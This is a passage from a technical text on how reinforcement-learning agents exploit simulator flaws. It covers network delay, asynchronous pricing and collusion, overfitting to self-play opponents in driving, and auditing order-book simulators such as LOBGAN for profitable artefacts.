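Suppose a market is quiet 90% of the time, with 10 quote changes a second and a delay of 5 ms, and busy the other 10%, with 110 changes a second and a delay of 55 ms. The averages are the same as in the earlier example, at 20 changes a second and 10 ms, so a model that uses them as constants gives an 18% chance that the quotes change during the delay. The true chance is 5% in quiet periods and 99.8% in busy ones. If the agent makes a decision after every quote change, 55% of its decisions fall in busy periods, and the overall chance is 57%. Drawing delays at random from the correct distribution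 wouldn't fix this error, because the draws would not depend on how busy the market was. Replaying recorded delays would fix it, provided the simulator also replays the market activity from the same moments.

Purves and Liò tested several delay models with a framework that runs the agent and its environment as separate programs. A third program between them delays or drops messages, so the same policy can train with simulated delays and then run over a real network. In tests on real hardware, a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) ran the environment and a desktop computer ran the policy.

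One task was CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent keeps a pole upright by pushing the cart beneath it left or right. The agent earns one point per step, up to 500. Purves and Liò trained ten policies with no delay, ten with a fixed delay of 50 ms, and ten with a random delay averaging 30 ms plus a 2% chance of losing each message. The table shows their average scores.

| Training | Simulation, no delay | Simulated Wi-Fi | Real Ethernet | Real Wi-Fi | Degraded Wi-Fi |
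|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 495 | 310 | 288 | 173 | 92 |
| Fixed delay | 482 | 468 | 425 | 348 | 218 |
| Random delay and loss | 476 | 472 | 458 | 442 | 378 |

Training with random delays and losses lowered the score by 19 points in the simulation without delay and raised it by 286 on degraded Wi-Fi. The pattern was similar but weaker in a second task, where the agent finds a key and unlocks a door. On degraded Wi-Fi, success rates were 44% after training with no delay, 64% with a fixed delay and 74% with random delays and losses.

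Purves and Liò used real networks and computers but simulated the pole and the door. For the degraded Wi-Fi, they added artificial delays and losses to a real connection, bringing its average latency to 80 ms and its loss rate to 10%.

Latency can't explain all of the results. Policies trained with no delay scored 288 over an Ethernet cable with an average latency of 2 ms and no losses, slightly worse than their 310 on simulated Wi-Fi with 30 ms of latency. Moving the environment to another computer lowered their score more than the network model would have predicted, perhaps partly because of the Raspberry Pi's processing time.

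Purves and Liò conclude that variation and loss do more harm than a constant delay. In a further test on degraded Wi-Fi, agents scored 275 after training with a fixed delay of 50 ms, 315 with random delays and 308 with losses alone. But in the main experiment, the fixed-delay score was 218 for what appears to be the same training and test. This 57-point difference is larger than the 40-point difference between fixed and random delays. The fixed delay was also well below the test network's 80 ms average, so a fixed delay of 80 ms might have done better. The evidence is stronger for training with delay, variation and loss together than for any ranking of the three.

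The framework can record delays and replay them in training, but the policies in these experiments trained with delays drawn from a normal distribution fitted to measurements. That distribution has a mean of 30 ms and a standard deviation of 10 ms, so one delay in 20 exceeds 46 ms. On the real Wi-Fi, one round trip in 20 took more than 68 ms, although that includes some computing time. Realistic delays also slow training. The framework completed about 100,000 CartPole steps an hour with no network, 50,000 with a simulated network and 20,000 on the separate computers.

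### Robots that finish at different times

Actions can also become asynchronous because some take longer than others. In *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small wheeled robots to build structures from blocks and ramps. A robot might need a second to move forward one block from a standstill, less if already moving, and longer if it has to turn. All the robots finished each action together in the training simulator, but a real robot that is still moving finishes its current action before it accepts a new one, so it may not be where its teammates expect.

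Zhao and colleagues trained the policies in this fast, synchronous simulator and tested them in a slower one with asynchronous actions. They tried two remedies. In the first, they replaced 30% of actions in training with a command to stop, which imitates actions that fail or finish late. In the second, they ran the policies in the asynchronous simulator, recorded some of the situations the robots got into, and started further training in the synchronous simulator from those situations. Each result for the asynchronous simulator comes from 30 episodes.

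| Training | Building task, synchronous | Building task, asynchronous | Competition, synchronous | Competition, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.9% | 46.7% | 72.8% | 43.3% |
| Random stops | 90.0% | 50.0% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| Recorded starting points | 98.5% | 66.7% | 75.7% | 53.3% |
| Both remedies | 99.4% | 76.7% | 72.1% | 66.7% |

In the competition, two teams each tried to build a two-floor structure, but there was only enough material for one structure. The success rate counts wins by either team, so it measures how often one of them finished, not how well one team played against the other.

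Random stops alone raised the number of successful episodes from 14 to 15 in the building task and from 13 to 14 in the competition, which could easily be chance. The recorded starting points helped more, and both remedies together raised the building task to 23 successes. The slower simulator also had continuous movement, while the training simulator had discrete steps, so the drop from 96.9% to 46.7% can't be attributed entirely to asynchrony.

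Zhao and colleagues call these differences a sim-to-real gap, but every percentage in the table comes from a simulator. They also ran the policies on physical robots, where one team obstructed its opponents by putting a block in their area, as it had in simulation. They give no success rates for the physical robots.

*Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge, 2026) measured timing effects on physical robots. Two robots collected parts from two machines and took them to a drop-off area, using a policy trained at 20 new commands a second. In simulation, raising the rate to as much as 120 commands a second shortened the distance travelled per part, and in the harder of two layouts it also increased the number of parts handled. On the physical robots, in the first layout, the number of parts handled rose when the rate doubled to 40 commands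 a second, then fell at higher rates. At 120, performance dropped sharply and a robot brushed against a box.

The robots' laser scanners produced 34.2 scans a second, so at 120 commands a second the policy chose three or four actions per scan. This can't be the whole explanation, because the simulated scanners ran at the same rate. Abdalwhab and colleagues also point to delays in communication, position estimation and the motors' control software, which the simulation left out or idealised. The physical test of overall performance was very small, with a single one-minute run for each rate in each layout. It shows that a command rate chosen in simulation needs checking on the robot, but it doesn't establish the best rate.

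### Simulation compared with emulation

Emulation runs the real software in real time under artificial conditions, so it includes many delays that a simulator's designer might forget. *Emulation vs Simulation* (Valentine, Mazilu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods for congestion control over low-orbit satellite links. Congestion control is the part of the software that decides how much data a sender may have in transit at once. If it allows too much, queues build up and everyone's data arrives later. The decision is harder over satellite links because the route keeps changing, and the round-trip time changes with it.

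The simulator was event-driven, and its clock stopped whenever a learning agent chose an action. Valentine and colleagues explain that this removed the delay between observing the network and acting on it, so even an oversized, slow model had no disadvantage. A policy trained this way would first encounter that delay in live use. The emulation used the Linux networking software that many real computers run, and its clock never stopped. It ran on a single computer that imitated satellite links.

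Valentine and colleagues tested five conventional controllers and Orca, which uses a learned policy to adjust a conventional controller's decisions. When two senders shared a link, simulation and emulation mostly agreed on how fairly the conventional controllers divided it. But Orca looked much fairer in simulation than in emulation, whether or not the senders had the same round-trip time.

The paused clock could have contributed to this, but the two versions of Orca were also trained differently. Valentine and colleagues had to retrain the simulated version with the soft actor-critic algorithm, while the original used TD3. They think the differences in training probably caused the discrepancy. Running one trained controller in both environments would remove this confound, and adding its measured computing time to the simulation would then show how much the paused clock matters. Orca's results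 agreed on other measures. It adapted slowly to changing conditions in both environments, and two Orca senders together used the link about equally efficiently in each.

A test with the conventional controller BBRv3 isolates the effect of missing software more clearly. Valentine and colleagues changed the link's capacity, round-trip time and loss rate during a run, and compared three versions of the simulator with the emulation. The most basic version couldn't space packets out over time, which BBRv3 needs to do. Adding this feature brought the simulation closer to the emulation until packet losses began. Adding Linux's time-based loss detection reduced the remaining difference, but details such as timer precision and rounding still caused small mismatches. A simulator can therefore model network latency accurately and still get the timing wrong inside the sender's computer.

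Emulation can't run faster than real time, so training an agent in it is slow, and other activity on the computer changes the timing slightly from run to run. Valentine and colleagues therefore favour training in simulation and testing in emulation, once the developer has dealt with the main differences between them. A trading firm could do something similar by running its actual trading program in real time against a simulated exchange.

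### How timing changes the competition

The studies so far concern how delay affects a given policy, but when competitors are also learning, timing can change the strategies they learn. Researchers have examined this with pricing agents, which sometimes learn to keep prices high without being told to cooperate. If two agents change their prices at the same time, each can respond to the other's last move in a regular pattern, and when one raises its price, the other may quickly follow.

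Murthy and Pandey (2026), in *Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing*, simulated two firms whose pricing agents learned by deep reinforcement learning. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of 0.473, and the price that maximises the firms' joint profit is 0.925. The collusion index Δ shows where the average price p lies between the two:

Δ = (p − 0.473)/(0.925 − 0.473).

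In the synchronous version, both firms updated their prices every 0.5 units of time. In the asynchronous version, each firm updated at random moments, on average once per unit of time. Murthy and Pandey also varied the delay before each firm saw the other's price. They trained five pairs of agents in each condition.

| Updates | Delay in seeing the rival's price | Average price | Collusion index |
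|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | None | 0.785 | 0.69 |
| Asynchronous | None | 0.635 | 0.36 |
| Asynchronous | 0.5 | 0.619 | 0.32 |
| Asynchronous | 1 | 0.599 | 0.28 |
| Asynchronous | 2 | 0.609 | 0.30 |

Asynchrony alone accounts for 0.33 of the total fall of 0.41. The effect of latency is less certain, because the further fall from 0.36 to 0.28 is about as large as the standard deviation between runs, and Murthy and Pandey compared each condition only with the synchronous one. The small rise at the longest delay could also be due to chance.

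The synchronous firms updated twice as often, which could also have affected the result. A smaller set of runs helps to rule this out. With random updates averaging two per unit of time and no delay, the index was 0.40, still far below 0.69. At five updates per unit of time, training became unstable. Two of the five runs produced prices far above the joint-profit level, and the other three had an index of about 0.35.

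The firms earned about 20% more in the synchronous simulation than with asynchronous updates and a delay of 1. A developer who trained pricing agents synchronously could therefore overestimate their profits in an asynchronous market. However, Murthy and Pandey trained new agents for each condition and didn't test synchronously trained agents in an asynchronous market, so the size of that sim-to-real gap is unknown. The whole study was simulated, with only two firms, and longer training might have allowed the asynchronous agents to learn to collude.

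The effect also depends on what the agents can see. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) tested three versions of a Q-learning agent. They varied the probability q that one firm updates its price when the other does, from 0 (independent updates) to 1 (always together). Agents that saw nothing of their rival colluded only when updates were sufficiently synchronised. Agents that saw the rival's average price since their own last update also needed a high q to collude. Agents that saw the rival's current price still colluded when updates were independent.

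To see how the agents sustained high prices, Conjeaud and colleagues forced one firm to cut its price after training and recorded how the other responded. They compared these responses with those of untrained agents and looked for patterns in which the other firm punished the cut. More synchronised updates made such patterns more common among agents that could observe their rival.

The results for agents that see current prices are hard to reconcile. Murthy and Pandey's agents also saw the rival's current price when there was no delay, yet asynchrony cut their collusion index almost in half. Their agents could choose any price between 0 and 2, while Conjeaud and colleagues' agents chose from a short list. A short list may make it easier for agents to settle on the same high price. The learning algorithms also differed. A developer can't assume that adding random update times to a simulator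 will make its agents compete as they would in a live market.

Petrol stations provide real-world evidence on synchronised pricing. Since 2001, Western Australia has required stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day. Conjeaud and colleagues report that most academic studies link the rule to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany also made petrol prices more visible to customers but let stations choose when to change them, and competition increased. The two markets differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of timing, but it is consistent with the simulations.

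## Choosing the other agents to train against

A simulator with exact rules and realistic delays can still produce a bad policy if the other agents in it have habits that real participants lack. In this form of simulator exploitation, called overfitting to opponents, the policy learns the best reply to those habits, which may be a poor reply to anyone else.

### How a policy overfits

In an invented example, a rival has just bought some shares and will next either buy more or sell. The agent can buy, sell, or quote (offer to do both). The rival buys more 55% of the time in the simulator but 45% of the time in the live market. The table shows the agent's profit in dollars.

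| Agent's action | If the rival buys | If the rival sells | Average in the simulator | Average live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 10 | −10 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Sell | −10 | 10 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Quote | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training favours buying every time, which earns $1.00 in the simulator and loses $1.00 live. Quoting earns less in training but makes money against both rivals. A live rival who noticed that the agent always buys could sell every time, and the agent would then lose $10 per trade.

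The difference between the two rivals is easy to miss. A developer would need about 100 observations of the live rival for the gap between 45% and 55% to reach two standard errors, and many more if the rival's habits depend on the situation.

Each way of supplying the other agents leaves something different for a policy to exploit.

| Other agents | What a policy can exploit | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
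| Recordings | They never react | Results change when the others can react |
| Hand-written rules | Predictable reactions, such as always giving way | Many more failures among other kinds of agent |
| Imitations of people | Mistakes in situations missing from the records | Rewards that follow strange behaviour by the imitators |
| Copies of the policy (self-play) | Conventions that only the copies share | Excellent results with copies, poor results with strangers |
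| A varied population | Habits that all its members share | Failures against a type missing from training |

### Recordings and hand-written rules

The most direct comparisons of these choices come from driving research. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) trained one set of policies among recorded road users and another among rule-based drivers, in a simulator built on recordings of real traffic. The rule-based drivers followed their recorded paths, but a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model set their speed based on the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. The policies lost reward for collisions and leaving the road. The table gives the percentage of test episodes with a collision.

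| Trained among | Tested among rule-based drivers | Tested among recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based drivers | 6.50% | 25.15% |
| Recordings | 4.91% | 8.67% |

Fu and colleagues think the policies exploited the way rule-based drivers stopped for them, and so had little reason to learn to avoid collisions. Some collisions with a recorded car are unavoidable because it can't brake in response, but both sets of policies faced the same recordings, so this doesn't explain the difference between 25.15% and 8.67%. The policies trained among recordings even did slightly better among rule-based drivers.

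This is not a reason to train a trading agent on recordings, because recorded traders never react to the agent's orders, which makes large orders look cheaper than they are. In driving, the same flaw makes the task harder, since recorded drivers never brake for the agent.

Driving policies can also overfit to recordings. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained in recorded traffic caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of tests in recorded traffic, but in 0.8–1.2% of tests where every car used the same policy.

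### Imitations of people

A network trained to imitate people can react to other agents, and it usually behaves more like a human than a rule-based agent does. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) scored simulated traffic for realism. Real recordings scored 0.80, an imitation model called SMART 0.74, rule-based drivers 0.67 and self-play drivers 0.64.

But realistic traffic isn't necessarily competent. In tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, SMART had a collision in 4.4% of cases when it drove one car among recorded ones, and in 6.1% when it drove all the cars. Its 52 days of driving data contained few examples of how to respond to another imitator's mistake. A policy that trains in this traffic may learn to handle accidents that people rarely cause, or to exploit the imitators' mistakes. The learned generators of market orders described earlier have the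 same weakness.

### Self-play and its conventions

In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. The opponents improve as the agent does, and the developer doesn't have to write rules for their behavior or collect data on it.

This works best in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess. In these games, a policy that is part of a Nash equilibrium does at least as well on average against any opponent as it does against its equilibrium opponent.

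The guarantee no longer holds when players also need to coordinate. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each can pass on its left or its right. They pass safely if both choose left or both choose right, and crash otherwise. One self-play run may settle on left and another on right. Each policy scores perfectly with copies of itself, but the two crash whenever they meet. So even in a perfectly accurate simulated game, training may find a different equilibrium from the one real participants use.

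Driving has many such conventions. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. Markets also have conventions, and more than two participants, so the guarantee for chess doesn't cover them either.

### Swapping partners between training runs

A developer can look for private conventions by training the same agents several times and then mixing agents from different runs. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure of this called joint policy correlation. Each run starts from different random numbers and produces a policy for player 1 and a policy for player 2. The developer tests every player 1 with every player 2 and calculates

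loss = (average score with partners from the same run − average score with partners from other runs) / average score with partners from the same run.

With five runs there are 25 pairs, of which five trained together and 20 did not.

Lanctot and colleagues tried this on laser tag, a game in which two players with a limited view move around a grid and earn a point for hitting the other twice with a light beam. Both players learned at the same time, each treating the other as part of its environment. The scores are their combined points per episode.

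| Map | Same run | Different runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Middle | 23.06 | 9.06 | 60.7% |
| Largest | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |

The paper gives a loss of 62.5% for the middle map, slightly more than its average scores imply. The loss grew with the size of the map, as the players saw less of it at a time. In two other games, where players collected apples or walked to separate destinations, the losses were only 0.3% and 2.2%, presumably because neither player had to respond much to the other.

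The players' combined score doesn't show which of them did worse. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, that total never changes, so a developer would have to compare the players' individual scores. A trading firm could do this by testing its agent against simulated rivals from other runs and recording only the agent's profit.

A small loss is also limited evidence that a policy will work with real participants. All the partners come from the same training method and simulator, so they may share habits that people don't have.

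### What more self-play does in driving

Recent simulators can generate centuries of driving experience in a day, so researchers have tested whether more self-play solves the problem. Distelzweig and colleagues trained policies for 100 billion steps of 0.1 seconds, or about 317 years of driving. They rewarded the policies only for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They then tested the policies in 1,000 scenes chosen for difficult interactions, with different kinds of surrounding traffic.

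| Surrounding traffic | Collisions caused by the policy | Reached its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play drivers like itself | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Trained drivers, aggressive style | 0.9% | 96.2% |
| Trained drivers, normal style | 3.4% | 88.8% |
| Rule-based drivers | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| Imitations of people | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Trained drivers, cautious style | 5.9% | 76.0% |
| Recordings | 21.2% | 63.7% |

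The policy caused over six times as many collisions among cautious drivers as among aggressive ones. Its reward didn't include comfort or lane-keeping, so it probably learned to drive assertively and to rely on others doing the same. It would then be less prepared for a car that hesitates or gives way than for one that pushes ahead.

The result with recordings is harder to interpret because recorded cars can't react. A rule-based planner caused collisions in only 3.1% of the same tests, so many of the policy's collisions were avoidable. But the planner reached its goal in 21.2% of the tests, and it was safe partly because it didn't get very far.

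Throughout the 100 billion steps of training, the policy caused about ten times as many collisions among rule-based drivers as among drivers like itself, with no steady improvement. The gap was even larger for a second policy, whose reward also covered comfort and keeping to the lane. Collision rates in self-play were close to zero the whole time, so those results alone would not have revealed the problem.

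### Adding a little human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues kept self-play but penalised the policy for departing from human behaviour. They first trained a small network, the anchor, to imitate human drivers. During self-play they added a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the policy's action probabilities π differ from the anchor's probabilities τ in the same situation:

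D(τ, π) = Σ τ(a) × log(τ(a)/π(a)), summed over the possible actions a.

Suppose the anchor brakes with probability 0.9 and otherwise keeps going. The divergence is 0.37 for a policy that brakes half the time and 3.8 for one that brakes 1% of the time. The penalty is therefore large mainly for policies that almost never do what people usually do.

The table compares collision rates in 10,000 new scenes. The rates for driving among copies include all collisions, while the rates for driving with recordings include only collisions that the tested car caused.

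| Training method | Human driving data | Collisions among copies | Caused collisions with recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 6.1% | 1.6% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut collisions with recorded traffic by two thirds, and 30 hours cut them no further. By itself, the anchor trained on 30 minutes of data completed only 37% of its tests without colliding or leaving the road, compared with 97% for the policy it guided. The policy seems to have learned to drive through self-play, with the human data influencing which of several workable ways of driving it learned.

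The penalty also increased the policy's average time to complete an episode from 3.8 to 6.4 seconds. Among the collisions the policy caused, the share severe enough to change its speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

Besides the 30 minutes of data, the simulator also used real road layouts, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. Policies trained with only ten scenes caused collisions in about 14% of tests with recordings, with or without the 30-minute anchor. Training on a varied set of scenes reduced collisions far more than the anchor did.

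The 2.1% for ordinary self-play is also much lower than the 9.5% that Distelzweig and colleagues measured with recordings in 1,000 randomly chosen scenes. The two percentages can't be compared directly because the studies used different rewards and definitions of fault, although both used versions of the same simulator and data. In both studies, self-play policies did worse with recorded people than with copies of themselves.

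*TerraZero* (2026), which describes another driving simulator, criticises anchoring because it ties self-play to recorded behaviour and discourages exploration beyond it. This could be a serious drawback in trading, where a successful new strategy may need to differ from what traders usually do. A developer could avoid this by anchoring only the simulated rivals and leaving the trading agent unanchored.

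### Populations of varied agents

Another approach is to train against many policies, so that no single opponent's habits are worth exploiting. Lanctot and colleagues describe a general method called policy-space response oracles:

1. Give each player one policy that acts at random.
2. Simulate every combination of the players' policies and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use the table to decide how often each player should use each of its policies.
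4. Train a new policy for each player against the other players' mixtures, add it to the player's set and return to step 2.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the old policies matter. If training starts with a player who always chooses rock, the best reply is paper, and the best reply to paper is scissors. An agent that trains only against the latest policy then returns to rock and repeats the cycle forever. If it keeps all three policies and uses the equilibrium mixture in step 3, each gets a probability of one third, and no new policy can beat the mixture.

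In larger games, an equilibrium may give some old policies zero probability, so new policies can overfit to those that remain. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy a minimum probability. The table in step 2 grows very quickly with the number of players and policies, so they used a faster approximation for their experiments. It trains a fixed number of levels in parallel, and each level learns to play against the levels below it.

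With ten levels, the loss from swapping partners in laser tag fell from 34.2% to 5.5% on the smallest map and from 71.7% to 15.0% on the largest. On the largest map, the score fell slightly with partners from the same run, from 20.15 to 18.72, but rose from 5.71 to 15.90 with partners from other runs. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels, since the loss was 24.6% with three levels and 15.6% with five.

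Training one network with many different rewards produces variety with less compute. At the start of each episode, every simulated driver receives its own weights for penalties, such as those for collisions and uncomfortable braking. The network takes these weights as input, so it can drive cautiously with one set and aggressively with another. Gigaflow, a large self-play system from 2025, made this method prominent. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, it trained for ten days on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving and produced robust policies, but its developers had to choose a suitable range for every weight.

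In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a similar system on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They tested it in CARLA, a separate driving simulator with its own rule-based traffic. Their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100 on the main set of routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow.

Collisions with other road users explain little of this difference. Of the two policies, the one that was better at completing routes hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did, and most of its infractions were at traffic lights and stop signs. Its networks were also about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and it had never trained on CARLA's maps. Both systems used varied drivers, so the comparison can't show how much the variety helped.

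Some failures suggest habits the policy learned by training with copies of itself. When it pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, both cars sometimes braked, and each then waited indefinitely for the other to move. In training, one of the copies may have learned to give way, but CARLA's rule-based driver didn't give way.

The policy had no reward for stopping at stop signs, so self-play taught it to stop mainly when it needed to give way to another vehicle. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, there was no vehicle the policy needed to give way to. In another 24%, it did give way, but stopped before or after the sign.

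### Simulated attackers and customers

In simulators for cyber defence, the most important opponent is the attacker. Suppose that a simulated attacker always targets machine 1 of a ten-machine network. The defender loses 2 points for each step that a machine is under the attacker's control and 1 point for restoring a machine. A policy that watches only machine 1 and restores it after one step loses 3 points per attack. If a live attacker chooses among the ten machines at random, and an unnoticed attack lasts 50 steps, the average loss is

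0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.3 points.

Hicks and colleagues accept fixed attackers for finding bugs early in development. For later training, they recommend attackers that act partly at random, switch strategies, adapt and, if possible, learn alongside the defender. They also suggest using language models as attackers. This advice comes from specialists' experience rather than a controlled comparison. Attackers that learn alongside the defender can develop habits specific to that training run, so it would be worth testing the defender against attackers from other runs.

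Simulating ordinary users matters as much as simulating attackers. If nobody in the simulator needs the network for work, a defender can disconnect every suspicious machine with little penalty. Hicks and colleagues warn that such a policy may stop attacks but seriously disrupt normal traffic. They recommend recording not only the defender's average reward but also which machines it acts on and how often attacks succeed. In the example above, these records would show that the defender never touched nine of the ten machines.

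Agents that help customers can have a similar problem when a language model plays the customer in training. Liu and colleagues tested how well language models turn requests into commands for other software. When the requests changed from English to Chinese, the error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% for GPT-5 and from 5.5% to 46.5% for Qwen3-Next-80B, both models from 2025. The models often understood the request but filled in Chinese values where the software expected English ones. A simulated customer who writes only in clear English would never reveal this error. The tests varied only the language, so they don't measure how well a simulated customer matches a real one in other ways, such as leaving out details or changing the request halfway through.

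## Searching a simulator for exploits

A developer can look for exploits before training the agent that will go live. A sensible order is to start with cheap tests and finish with a learning agent:

1. Run the simulator without an agent and compare its statistics with real records.
2. Send it a fixed series of orders, and compare the result with a matching run that leaves them out.
3. Try crude strategies that ought not to make money.
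4. Train an agent to find profit, and inspect the policy it learns.
5. Repair the simulator and repeat the tests.

In 2023, Coletta and colleagues carried out most of these steps with LOBGAN, the generator of market orders that Coletta, Moulin and colleagues had trained the year before. They distinguish interactive realism, where the simulated market responds realistically to an agent, from realism in isolation, where the market looks real when no agent is trading in it. A replay has perfect realism in isolation because its output is a real record, but it has very little interactive realism.

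### Comparing statistics without the agent

*Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2019) collects stylised facts, which are regularities that researchers have found in many real markets. For example, price changes more than 20 minutes apart are almost uncorrelated, but large changes tend to come in clusters. In most stock markets, trading is busiest at the start and end of the day. A developer can check a simulated market for each of these facts.

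*LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of comparison into scores. It calculates a quantity such as the spread throughout the real and generated data, then measures how far apart the two distributions are. One measure is total variation, the share of probability in the wrong place. Another is the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far the misplaced probability would have to move. If the real spread is always 1 cent, a generator whose spread is always 2 cents and one whose spread is always 10 cents both have a total variation of 1, but their Wasserstein distances before rescaling are 1 and 9 cents.

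LOB-Bench also compares distributions under particular conditions, such as the spread at each hour of the day, and at different points in a simulation. Nagy and colleagues tested five generators and found that their errors grew as the simulations went on. They also trained a network to tell real sequences of order-book states from generated ones, which can reveal differences that a fixed list of statistics misses. On Alphabet shares, this network scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored about 1 against a simple statistical model of the order book.

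Researchers now use these scores to rank generators. *Painting the market* (Backhouse, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the order book as an image, uses a network to fill in the next 100 states at once, and reports the best results so far on LOB-Bench's Wasserstein measure. That ranking doesn't depend on how the network would respond to an agent's order.

A simulator that fails these comparisons needs more work, but passing them is weak evidence that an agent can safely train in it. Vyetrenko and colleagues point to earlier research in which randomly acting traders reproduced realistic prices, spreads and even market impact. Noble and colleagues' basic simulator matched the mix of order types, the average volatility and most five-minute price changes of Pfizer shares over 1,000 simulated hours, but it got the response to large orders wrong, as described earlier.

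LOB-Bench does include one measure of response. For each type of event, it averages the price change over the next l events:

R(l) = average of (price l events later − price now) × direction,

where the direction is +1 for events that should raise the price and −1 for those that should lower it. The best generator's averages were within 2.45 ticks of the real ones, while another's were off by 126. But R(l) measures what usually follows an order, including the later purchases of a buyer who has split a large order. A generator can therefore match it perfectly and still respond wrongly to an agent's single purchase.

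### Injecting orders against a paired control

In paired runs like those described for ABIDES, the average difference in price is the impact of the agent's orders:

impact = E[price with the orders] − E[price without them].

If the price starts at $100 and ends at $100.30 with the orders but $100.10 without them, the impact is 20 cents, because the other 10 cents of the rise would have happened anyway.

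Coletta and colleagues used such pairs to compare LOBGAN with a replay, starting from 60 moments over two days. In one test, an agent bought steadily for five minutes with market orders that made up about 70% of trading. The price rose further in the replay than in LOBGAN, because the recorded traders did not replace the asks the agent had used up. When the agent stopped, the recorded orders quickly returned the price to its historical level. In LOBGAN, the price rose more slowly as the buying continued, then fell until about two thirds of the rise remained, much as prices do in studies of real metaorders.

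In the next test, the agent kept a limit order for 750 shares at the best bid for five minutes, and its purchases came to about 60% of trading. This raised LOBGAN's price more than the market orders had, which revealed a weakness. Large limit orders do move real prices, but Coletta and colleagues had not expected them to have a greater effect than market orders.

To find the cause, they fixed LOBGAN's inputs one at a time at an unusually low or high value while the market ran for 20 minutes. Fixing the total number of waiting shares made no meaningful difference, but fixing the order-book imbalance (the share of waiting orders near the best prices that are bids) changed the price a great deal. When the imbalance was high, LOBGAN generated a larger proportion of purchases and the price climbed. Imbalance predicts price changes in real markets too, but LOBGAN relied on it too heavily, and an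 agent can change it just by placing orders.

Newer generators often have no such list of inputs. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model*, Mohl, Bismuth and colleagues (2026) studied a network that receives only a stream of market messages. Estimates made from its internal state explained about 59% of the variation in the recent imbalance between buying and selling pressure, compared with almost none for an untrained copy. When they altered the state to represent more buying pressure, the network gave a higher probability to a purchase in the next message. An auditor could use this method to find what a generator responds to, then check whether an agent can produce the same effect with orders it can afford.

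### Strategies that ought not to profit

Coletta and colleagues next tried three simple strategies. Each started with no shares and closed its position at the end, so any profit was in cash.

The simplest strategy was a market maker that kept a bid and an ask of equal size at fixed distances from the best prices, moving them every five seconds. It made no forecast and didn't adjust its prices when it had bought too much, yet it made money consistently at a range of distances. Real market making can be very profitable, but Coletta and colleagues considered this consistency unrealistic for such a crude strategy. It wasn't profitable when it quoted exactly at the best prices, because its orders filled so often that it built up a large position and had to pay to get rid of it.

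The next strategy took advantage of LOBGAN's reliance on imbalance:

1. The agent keeps a bid for 200 shares one tick below the best bid, and an ask for 20 shares one tick above the best ask. If 300 shares were waiting on each side, the imbalance rises from 0.50 to 500/820 ≈ 0.61.
2. LOBGAN generates more purchases, and the price rises.
3. Some generated sellers trade with the agent's bid, so the agent collects shares as the price climbs.
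4. After ten minutes the agent sells all its shares with a market order. The sale lowers the price, but by less than the agent has gained.

Without the small ask, the agent collected too many shares and the price rose too fast for other bids to fill in below it, so the final sale was expensive. Coletta and colleagues also tried using market orders to push the price up, which worked, but the cost of selling at the end exceeded the gain.

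The third strategy relied on how LOBGAN turns the network's output into orders. The network outputs a distance from the best price, and the simulator uses it to calculate the order's price. Suppose the best ask is $101 and the network generates an ask $1 above it, at $102. If the agent has just offered a small number of shares at $99, the best ask is $99 and the same output becomes an ask at $100. Every later generated ask also shifts down while the agent's order stays there, so the agent can keep lowering the price by maintaining such an order. Meanwhile, it sells shares it doesn't own through a larger order for 300 shares, and buys them back later for less. This was consistently profitable, and better predictions from the network would not have prevented it, because the fault was in the pricing rule.

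An auditor can also run a crude strategy with larger and larger positions. Noble and colleagues tested a strategy that followed a predictive signal. When the simulator left out market impact, the strategy earned more the more shares it could hold, but with impact, profit levelled off or fell beyond a certain size. Profit that keeps growing with position size is a warning sign that the simulator may be leaving out market impact.

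In an early example from the simulator ABIDES, Byrd and colleagues had a trader place a single large buy order. The trader's average profit rose from $2,633 to $12,502 as they increased the size of the order, because the purchase itself raised the price. The trader placed no other orders, so the profit was probably the market value of shares it still held. Selling them would have pushed the price back down, which is a good reason to make every test strategy close its position before counting the profit.

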